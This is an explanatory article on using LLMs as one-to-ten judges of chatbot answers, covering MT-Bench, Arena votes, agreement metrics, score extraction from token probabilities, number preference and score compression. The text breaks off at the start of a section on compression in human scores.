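# LLM-judged chat quality, human preference and the one-to-ten rating scale

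## What are LLM judges, and which human ratings are they compared with?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare the answers of other language models. The grade is often a number from one to ten. Developers use LLM judges to test new chatbots, and researchers use the average scores or verdicts to rank models. The practice took hold in 2023, largely because a judge model can grade thousands of answers without anyone recruiting and paying human raters. Its value depends on whether the grades match what people prefer. This is hard to check because "what people prefer" can mean a stranger's vote on a website, a graduate student's considered comparison or a panel's numerical rating.

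Researchers turned to LLM judges because answers to open-ended requests are hard to grade automatically. A short program can mark a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but a request for a travel blog post has no single right answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) judged it extremely difficult to write a rule-based program to grade such answers. They also found the older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, ineffective for this task. Human graders can do the work, but they are slow and must be paid. The team paid its graders $20 for every 20 questions and collected about 3,000 votes on six chatbots. It therefore tried GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, as a substitute, expecting this to work because developers had often trained such models on human feedback. The team reported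 over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human votes.

### Two ways to grade an answer

Suppose a person asks two chatbots, "My neighbour's dog barks every night. Write a note I can leave at the door." Chatbot A returns three friendly sentences that mention when the dog barks and leave room for a phone number. Chatbot B returns a full page with a summary of typical noise rules, dog-training tips and a formal letter.

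In single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge receives the request and one answer, and outputs a number. It might give A's note an 8 and, in a separate run where it sees neither that note nor its score, give B's page a 7. The evaluator repeats this over many requests and averages the scores for each chatbot. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the request and both answers in one prompt, and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". A battle consists of one request, two chatbots' answers to it and a verdict on which is better.

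Two scores can be converted into a verdict (8 beats 7, and two 8s tie), but the scores cannot be recovered from the verdict, because "A is better" fits both 8 against 7 and 3 against 2.

Scoring also requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison. On a single request, 20 chatbots need 20 scores but 190 comparisons. Evaluators often run every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position, and this doubles the number of comparisons to 380. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the evaluator replaces the judge model.

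### The one-to-ten instruction

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in the same 2023 paper, was an early benchmark that graded chatbots from one to ten. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. In one, the chatbot has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scored each of the chatbot's 160 answers, and the average became its MT-Bench score. GPT-4 itself got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94, and the open chatbot Vicuna-13B got 6.39. LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, got 2.61.

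The scoring instruction is only a few sentences long. It tells the judge to be impartial and to consider the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" of the response. The judge must first give a short explanation, then rate the response "on a scale of 1 to 10" in a fixed, machine-readable format. The example of this format uses a score of 5. The instruction does not describe what kind of response deserves a 3, a 5 or an 8, so the judge model has to interpret the scale itself. For questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics, a variant adds a reference solution and names only correctness and helpfulness as criteria.

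The scale is slightly older than MT-Bench. In March 2023, LMSYS, the research organisation that also launched Chatbot Arena, published *Vicuna*, a blog post in which GPT-4 scored the answers of five chatbots on a scale of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) listed chatbots' MT-Bench scores, given by GPT-4, next to the same chatbots' ratings based on public votes.

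The one-to-ten scale is still in use, though newer models have replaced the ones it was written for. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had their judges score both answers in a battle from one to ten on six criteria: adherence, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency. The average difference between the two answers' scores across the six criteria decides the battle. They ran each battle with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the winner changed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a one-to-ten version of a judge that rates a response against a list of quality criteria. Unlike MT-Bench, it labels the scores, from "very poor" for 1–2 to "excellent" for 9–10. Outside chat, *VoirDire* (2026) scores research papers from one to ten using descriptions from conference reviewing, where 1 is a strong reject and 10 a strong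 accept.

The ten-point scale is a convention, and evaluators can easily change it. The prompts in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, have blanks for the scale's lowest and highest numbers.

### What the human raters do

The largest set of human ratings comes from Arena, a public site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 82 million by June 2026 (Arena, 2026). A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes by choosing "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The chatbots' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

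The site asks voters to compare answers rather than score them because it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric across so many different people, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explained. Arena gives voters no criteria. Its *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Helpfulness on Arena is therefore whatever served the person who wrote the request, and two voters can choose differently without either being mistaken. For example, someone who wants a note to tape to the neighbour's door will pick chatbot A, while someone preparing a formal complaint may pick B.

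Arena found that writing style strongly affects its leaderboard, and it can adjust its rankings for length and formatting. Researchers who compare a judge with "the Arena ranking" need to specify whether they mean the adjusted or the unadjusted one.

Each text battle gets one vote, from the user who wrote the prompt, though a user can vote in as many battles as they like. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) implies this by describing the video arenas, added in August 2025, as the first in which several people could vote on the same pair. If an LLM judge disagrees with the only vote on a battle, the data can't show whether the judge made an error or chose what most people would have chosen. Individual votes are noisy in other ways too, so LMArena discards surplus copies of very common prompts, conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and votes from users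 with statistically anomalous patterns. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a new chatbot appears on the leaderboard.

In 2026 Arena began to show some scores from a reward model, which it trained on past human votes to predict new ones. The site labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough human votes arrive. Testing an LLM judge against AutoEval scores would mean comparing one model with another.

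Arena voters judge answers against their own standard, rather than against each other, only when they press the "both are bad" button. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test whether that standard changes over time. They took 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared within the same voter over time, so a change in who was voting does not explain it. In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so voters became harder to satisfy without changing which chatbot they preferred. If the same drift affects numerical ratings, a human rating of 7 from 2023 does not mean the same thing as a 7 from 2024.

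Expert comparisons are smaller and more controlled. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 of the benchmark's questions. The labelers read nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, including the list of six factors and the warning not to let length influence them, but were also asked to use the tie button sparingly. The list included helpfulness without defining it for either the labelers or GPT-4. Agreement between the labelers and GPT-4 therefore shows how well their judgments match when they have nearly the same instructions, whereas Arena voters get no instructions and judge answers to their own questions.

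Human panels that give numerical ratings come closest to what a one-to-ten judge does. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) uses absolute ratings on five separate criteria: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is narrower here because other qualities have their own scores. Chatbot B's page on barking dogs could score well on completeness and badly on conciseness, whereas an Arena voter has to combine all these qualities in one vote. Stanford CRFM also pointed out that a reader could not tell from a relative measure alone, such as GPT-4's Arena rating of 1162 at the time, whether the model made things up in 1% of its answers or in half of them.

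### Four kinds of agreement

A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" can mean that the judge and the humans prefer the same answer in a battle, rank chatbots in the same order, find the same gaps between chatbots, or give the same score. A judge can do well on one and badly on another, so Kargi and Salinas measure the first three separately.

**Same preferred answer.** The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of battles in which judge and person give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who toss coins will also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

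kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 70% raw agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance level depends on how often the raters use each verdict. If ties are allowed and both raters use all three verdicts equally often, chance falls to 33% and the same 70% gives a kappa of 0.55. If ties are not allowed and both raters pick the first answer 80% of the time, chance rises to 68% and kappa drops to about 0.06. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret if we don't know the chance level or whether ties were counted.

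A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that outputs A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds.

**Same order of chatbots.** Rank correlation compares two orderings, and 1 means that they are identical. Suppose people rank five chatbots from first to fifth, and a judge swaps the top two. Spearman's rho works from the difference d between each chatbot's two ranks:

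rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Two chatbots are each one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of chatbots. Five chatbots form ten pairs, and the judge orders nine correctly and one wrongly, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The same swap gives different values on the two measures, so a rho from one study is not comparable with a tau from another.

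Arena publishes a "rank spread" with each rank, which is the range of places a chatbot could hold given the uncertainty in the votes. If two chatbots' spreads overlap, the human votes are not enough to tell which is better, so swapping them is not really an error.

A judge can also rank chatbots in the same order as people do, even if it often disagrees with them on single battles. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 60% of battles, and a judge matches the human vote 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge will pick X in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of battles, so X still comes out ahead over thousands of battles.

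**Same gaps between chatbots.** In that example the order is right but the lead has shrunk from 60% to 54%. Measuring such gaps across a whole leaderboard takes a common scale, and the usual one comes from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each chatbot a strength θ, and the difference between two strengths sets the probability that one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed battle results most likely. Only differences matter, since adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the probabilities. To get more familiar numbers, Kargi and Salinas convert strengths to the Elo scale known from chess:

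Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points. Equal ratings mean an even chance, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. In December 2023, for example, Arena rated GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and an older GPT-4 at 1153, a 64-point gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 59% for GPT-4-Turbo.

Arena first used the Elo procedure, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site moved to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of battles, because most chatbots on the site stay fixed and the full record of battles is available. The published method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

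On this scale, X's 60% win rate over Y corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and the judge's 54% to only 28. A judge's errors can also widen gaps. If people's votes put three chatbots at 1100, 1200 and 1300 and a judge's verdicts put them at 1050, 1200 and 1350, the rank correlation is 1, but the top chatbot's chance of beating the bottom one rises from 76% to 85%. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, here (50 + 0 + 50)/3, or about 33 points.

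**Same score.** The strictest test asks whether a judge gives an answer the number that people give it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. Suppose a panel scores four answers 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a judge scores them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The order is identical, so rank correlation is 1. Yet the judge is three points too lenient on every answer. In the version of the ICC that tests for absolute agreement, the real differences between answers contribute a variance of 1.67, and the constant offset between the two raters contributes 4.5. The ICC is the first as a share of the total:

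ICC = 1.67 / (1.67 + 4.5) = 0.27

Another version of the ICC, which measures only consistency, ignores the offset and gives 1 for the same eight numbers, so a reported ICC means little unless the reader knows which version was used. An offset that is the same for every chatbot does not change their ranking, but it would make a rule such as "release the model if it averages 8" unreliable. Arena's votes cannot reveal an offset because they contain no scores. Detecting one requires ratings from people who use the same numerical scale as the judge.

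## How does a judge turn an answer into a number?

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Before each token it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(y) = e^(l(y)/T) / (sum of e^(l(k)/T) over all tokens k)

An LLM judge produces a score the same way it produces any other text. If the text so far ends in "Rating:", the model gives most of the probability to tokens such as "7", "8" and "9", and the software picks one of them. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so a judge that gives "8" a probability of 50% will output 8 in about half of its runs. Higher temperatures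 spread the probability more evenly.

Most evaluators read only the number that the judge writes, but some also use the probabilities behind it. They first have to find the right position in the output, because a written explanation may contain other digits. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) avoids the digits in phrases such as "Step 2" by looking for the digit that follows "Score:". A little probability may also go to tokens that aren't scores, so researchers usually rescale the scores' probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling may change very little. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), a model that rated news summaries with a single digit from 1 to 5 always put at least 99.97% of the probability on those five digits.

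### When "10" is two tokens

On a one-to-ten scale, the top score needs special care because some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and then "0", while others have a single token for it. In models that use two tokens, the probability of "1" as the first token covers both the worst score and the best one.

Suppose a judge gives an answer an 8 with probability 20%, a 9 with 50% and a 10 with 30%. The average, weighted by probability, is 9.1. A program that looks only at the first token counts a 10 as a 1 and gets 6.4. The error is larger for better answers. With 90% on 10 and 10% on 9, the correct average is 9.9, but the program gets 1.8.

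When "10" is split into two tokens, its probability is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability that "0" comes next. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) applies this method to labels in general, adding up the probabilities of each possible sequence of tokens. Another option is a scale on which every score is one token, such as 1 to 9. Decimal scores can also span several tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that one tokenizer may end 3.85 with the token "85" and another with "8" and "5", which makes the first token a noisy guide to the score. These problems don't affect evaluators who read the score from the finished text instead of using token probabilities.

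### The most probable score and the mean

Suppose a judge grades the two notes about the barking dog, and its probabilities are as follows.

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most probable score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 8 | 8.3 |
| Chatbot B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 8 | 7.7 |

The mean for A is 0.1 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.3. At temperature 0 the judge outputs 8 for both notes and they tie, but the mean still reflects that 9 is more likely than 7 for A and less likely than 7 for B. If the evaluator instead samples one score for each note at temperature 1, A wins 56% of the time, B wins 11%, and they tie 33%.

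The mean loses information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 8 and a judge that splits it evenly between 7 and 9 both have a mean of 8.

Probability-weighted scores for LLM judges go back to Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, a method for grading news summaries and dialogue. The team had noticed that one number often dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Judges also tended to output whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Their remedy was to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

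score = sum of p(s) × s over all scores s

With GPT-4 as the judge, weighting the scores raised their average Spearman correlation with human ratings of summaries only from 0.502 to 0.514, and Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argued that the many ties among the unweighted scores had inflated their tau.

Later work on chatbot answers supports the mean more strongly. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models as judges. They used RewardBench's 2,985 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and 1,132 pairs of MT-Bench answers on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the right winner and half a point for a tie. The mean beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered both single-answer scoring and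 pairwise formats.

When the judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 9 without a written explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench from 80.5% to 83.2%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 71.9% to 81.5%.

Almost all of the gain from using the mean score instead of the most probable one comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs. The mean was 72% accurate on those pairs, whereas a tie earns half a point. Breaking ties therefore adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. Where the most probable scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean therefore helps most when two answers are close in quality, as answers from two good chatbots often are.

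*JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that benchmark reports state the score range, the rule for extracting the score, and whether the score is a probability-weighted mean.

### Reasoning before the score

Under the MT-Bench instruction, the judge explains its assessment before giving a rating, which narrows the probabilities of the possible ratings. Once the judge has written that a note is friendly but doesn't mention the time of the barking, it computes the score from text that includes that sentence, and one number may become almost certain. A different explanation might have led to a different number, but the probabilities at the end of this one don't show that.

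Wang, Zhang and Choi ran each judge with and without a short explanation. On MT-Bench, the explanation reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 0.9 points to 0.3 on the 1-to-9 scale, and Llama-3.1-8B's from about 0.7 to 0.5. With this narrower spread, the mean lies closer to the most probable score and breaks ties less reliably.

An explanation can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on how the evaluator reads the score. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, adding an explanation raised accuracy from 71.9% to 74.9% when the evaluator used the most probable score, but lowered it from 81.5% to 78.7% when the evaluator used the mean. For GPT-4o, it raised accuracy slightly with both methods. Across all four judges, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. The experiment used one prompt design for each setting and judges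 from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

G-Eval reported better results with "chain-of-thought", which in this case was a list of evaluation steps that the judge wrote once for the whole task. The prompt for each summary then asked only for scores. The judge gave no opinion of the particular summary before scoring it, so the improvement doesn't show whether doing so helps.

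### Number preference

The probabilities depend on more than the answer, because a judge may output certain numbers more often than others whatever it is grading. This is called number preference. A judge that outputs 8 unusually often can give an 8 to both a slightly better and a slightly worse answer.

Number preference is hard to measure, since a judge that gives 70% of answers an 8 may simply have seen many answers that deserve one. Researchers can compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same texts, or see which numbers it produces when there is nothing to grade. A common summary of the scores' shape is kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit at one value and a few lie far away:

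kurtosis = (average of (score − mean)⁴) / (standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A normal, bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If 98 answers out of 100 get an 8 and the other two get a 3, the kurtosis is about 45. But kurtosis misses some kinds of number preference. If a judge gives half the answers a 1 and the other half a 10, the kurtosis is −2, which looks like no concentration at all.

Alignment training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training causes number preference. They compared the base and aligned versions of four open models: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models rated machine translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words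 from 0 to 9. Each final score was the average of ten samples at temperature 0.7.

Before alignment training, the scores were widely spread. Afterwards they clustered around 8, and their distributions were similar even for language pairs whose human ratings were distributed quite differently. For English-to-German translation, kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128 for Gemma, from 0.41 to 53 for Mistral and from 2.5 to 21 for Llama. The human ratings had a kurtosis of 1.5.

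The pattern is less consistent for translation. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and grammar dataset, but in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. It rose for Gemma on every language pair and for Qwen on just one. Sato and colleagues found less concentration for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, and suggested that these languages may be rarer in the alignment data. They couldn't check because the developers have not disclosed all of that data.

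Alignment training still made the models better judges of translation. Correlation with human ratings rose in 24 of the 28 combinations, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. The wide spread of the base models' scores was partly noise from models that barely followed the instruction. Across all models, those with higher kurtosis tended to agree less with people (a correlation of −0.60), but this doesn't prove that number preference caused the disagreement, since a weak judge could have both problems.

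The team tried three remedies on the aligned models, using English-to-German translation and one English grammar dataset:

- **Raising the temperature** spread the scores out. It did not make them more accurate, because agreement with people was already highest at each model's default temperature.
- **Calibration** reweights the sampled scores to match the distribution of human ratings. If a judge outputs 8 three times as often as people do, each 8 counts for a third as much. On translation, this lowered kurtosis for all four models, but correlation rose only from 0.35 to 0.38 for Llama, barely moved for Qwen and fell for the other two. On grammar, Llama's correlation collapsed from 0.18 to 0.02.
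- **Changing the score range** worked best, though not consistently. On grammar, moving from 0–9 to 1–5 raised correlation from 0.25 to 0.33 for Mistral and from 0.18 to 0.25 for Llama, but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.35 for Qwen. On translation, Gemma improved from 0.08 to 0.14 with a scale of 1 to 100, which is still very poor.

Sato and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to tune the range for each model and task, which takes some human ratings to tune against.

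These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and none of the tasks is chat. Newer judges' scores still depend on which numbers the scale uses. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on different scales and converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 range. On a scale from 6 to 7, an average of 16% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. The judge may be giving good answers a round 7, which is the top score on the first scale but converts to only 80 on the second.

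### Correcting the score with random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, estimate number preference by giving the judge nothing to grade. They ask it for a random whole number within the score range, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities it assigns to each number. A judge without a preference would give every number the same probability. The difference between this uniform distribution U and the judge's actual distribution P_random gives a correction B for each number y:

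B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

When the judge grades a real answer, the method adds the correction to the logit of each score and recomputes the probabilities:

corrected P(y) = softmax(l(y) + λ × B(y))

The final score is the mean of the corrected probabilities. The team used a set of human-rated texts to choose the strength λ, which lies between 0.1 and 1. The method therefore needs some human data, as well as access to the logits.

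In the example of the two notes, the judge scores from one to ten. If it picks 8 with a probability of 30% when asked for random numbers, and 7 and 9 with 10% each, it picks 8 three times as often as an unbiased judge would. At full strength (λ = 1), the method therefore divides the probability of 8 by three and rescales. A's probabilities for 7, 8 and 9 change from 10%, 50% and 40% to 15%, 25% and 60%, which raises its mean from 8.3 to 8.45. B's mean falls from 7.7 to 7.55, so the gap grows from 0.6 to 0.9 points. The most probable score, which was 8 for both notes, is now 9 for A and 7 for B.

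Asato and colleagues tested the method on five open judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version, they prompted the judge only for random numbers. In the second, they put the grading instruction first, in case the judge's preference for certain numbers depends on the task. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings before and after correction with the second version.

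| What the judge rates | Dataset | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | HelpSteer2 | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of news summaries | SummEval | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | STS-B | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | SemRel2024 | 0.563 | 0.617 |

The large gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average of the other four rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. An older calibration method, which measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", did better on HelpSteer2 (0.156) and SemRel2024 (0.628).

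The correction barely helped on HelpSteer2, the dataset closest to chatbot ranking. People most often gave its answers the top score of 4, while four of the five judges gave most answers a 3. But the judges rarely chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor result to the judges' limited ability. The result also shows that the numbers a model picks most often when asked for a random one can differ from those it overuses when grading.

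Models also differed in which numbers they favoured when asked for a random one. Llama favoured the highest numbers, as did Prometheus, a model trained for grading. Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce 1. Adding the grading instruction changed these patterns considerably, so an evaluator cannot measure a model's number preference once and reuse the result for every task.

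### When the probabilities are hidden

Researchers can read all the probabilities of an open model they run themselves. For commercial models, they depend on what the developer provides, which has decreased over time. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what was available for models released up to March 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 provide probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5 provides none, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide five, and only in some configurations. Google offered probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

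Five tokens are enough if the judge hesitates between 7, 8 and 9, but they can't show a full distribution over ten scores.

The usual substitute for the model's probabilities is to run the same prompt many times at temperature 1 and count how often each score appears. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023, with 20 samples per text, because GPT-4 did not provide probabilities at the time. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which grades solutions to research-level mathematics from one to ten, averages 64 runs per solution.

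An evaluator needs more samples to distinguish answers whose average scores are closer. In the example of the two notes, each score has a standard deviation of 0.64 points. With 20 samples per note, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to detect the true gap of 0.6. If the gap were 0.1, it would take about 330 samples per note for the gap to equal two standard errors. Reading the probabilities takes much less computation than sampling because it gives the mean in one run.

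Sampling works even if the model splits "10" into two tokens, because the program reads the finished number. If the judge explains itself before scoring, sampling also captures the variation between explanations that a single run misses, because each run produces a new one. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test whether averaging many of these runs would make up for the narrower probabilities.

Another substitute is to ask the judge to state its confidence. Hsiao had judges decide whether a text met a criterion and give their confidence from 0 to 100. On news summaries, stated confidence agreed better with expert ratings with each newer GPT model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while agreement for G-Eval's weighted scores rose and fell. But stated confidence is still a number the model writes, and earlier models tended to choose a few round values.

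## Why do scores bunch near the top, and what is lost when they do?

Number preference is one reason a judge gives many answers the same score. The answers may also all be good, or the judge may be unable to find the faults in the weak ones, or it may use the scale differently from people. A high average score is consistent with any of these explanations. The main danger for a ranking is compression, in which scores vary less than the quality they are meant to measure.

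### Ceiling effect, central tendency and severity

Suppose people score five answers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A judge shows a ceiling effect if it gives many of them the top score or nearly the top score:

| Human score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When scores bunch near the top, averaging over many requests may not recover the ranking people would give. Suppose people score chatbot X's two answers 10 and 4, and chatbot Y's two answers 6 each. X is ahead, by an average of 7 to 6. The judge gives X a 10 and an 8 and gives Y two 10s, so Y wins by an average of 10 to 9. X's weaker answer still lowers its average, but its best answer can't score higher than Y's because the scale stops at 10.

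Central tendency means avoiding both ends of the scale:

| Human score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

This judge halves every gap between scores but keeps the order, both for single answers and for chatbots' averages. Rounding can still cause ties. If people score one answer 7 and another 8, this judge should give them 6.5 and 7, and they tie if it rounds the 6.5 up.

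Severity is a constant tendency to score lower than people do, and leniency is the opposite:

| Human score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A judge's severity can change a ranking of chatbots only if the judge changes partway through the grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, equivalent to 1.2 points on a one-to-ten scale. If an evaluator graded one chatbot before such an update and another after it, the second would be at a large disadvantage.

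A judge's correlation with human scores does not show how harshly it scores. The 12 judges' correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters typically differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

Most of the recent evidence suggests that LLM judges are harsher than human raters, not more lenient. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated the same responses on a nine-point scale. Of these, 29 scored lower than the workers, and the median difference was 1.18 points. Random errors in the workers' ratings can't explain this, because such errors roughly cancel out when averaged. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna,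 Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven datasets with graded human ratings. All three scored lower than people on six of the datasets, including the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2.

A judge whose average score is close to the workers' can still be unreliable at a cutoff. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, but its scores were 17% less spread out and clustered near the pass mark of 7. It passed 78.4% of responses, compared with the workers' 61.1%.

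How severely judges score also depends on the prompt. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), telling judges to be strict lowered their average scores by 0.75 points on Korean essays and 0.61 on news summaries, with no clear effect on rankings. Telling them to be lenient changed the averages by less than 0.1.

### Judges that give almost everything a 10

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* provides an unusually clear example of a ceiling effect. Models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from one to ten, with 10 reserved for a completely correct and rigorous solution. Two Qwen models, especially the larger Qwen3-235B, gave scores close to 10 most of the time, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale on the same solutions. The quality of the solutions can't explain the Qwen scores, because five of the nine AI-written solutions to each problem were wrong.

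The Qwen judges still ranked solutions almost as well as the GPT-OSS judges. Given one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, Qwen3-235B scored the correct one higher 69% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 71%, counting a tie as half. The figures for the smaller Qwen and GPT-OSS models were 66% and 69%. Averaging 64 runs per solution probably helped, since the averages can differ even if most single runs tie. The models also differ in mathematical ability, so the ceiling may not explain the gap between them.

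Two judges given the same instruction and the same texts can use the scale very differently, and that finding probably carries over to chat. The amount of bunching may not, because a judge that finds no error in a proof has a reason to give it a 10, whereas nobody can say what makes a note about a barking dog "completely correct".

Scores also bunch near the top in evidence closer to chat. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers on each of 12 unusual scales, such as 3 to 4 or 0.74 to 8.74. On ten of these scales, the most common score was the highest available, and it made up 26% to 82% of the scores. Some answers were to difficult chat requests from Arena-Hard, but others were to mathematics, science and coding problems, where many answers may have deserved full marks.

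*Preserving What Matters* (2026) compared five models to choose one for writing summaries, and their scores bunched near the top. On three public datasets scored from one to ten, the widest spread among the models was 0.412 points, and every model averaged at least 9.972 on avoiding made-up content. We can't tell from scores like these whether the models were equally good or the judge missed their mistakes.

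Judges separate correct answers from wrong ones much better when they have the correct answer to compare against. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. The gap doubled when the judges were also given the correct answer, with averages of 4.90 and 1.60. Part of the compression therefore came from the judges' uncertainty. Most open-ended requests have no correct answer to give the judges.

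### Compression that comes from the human scores

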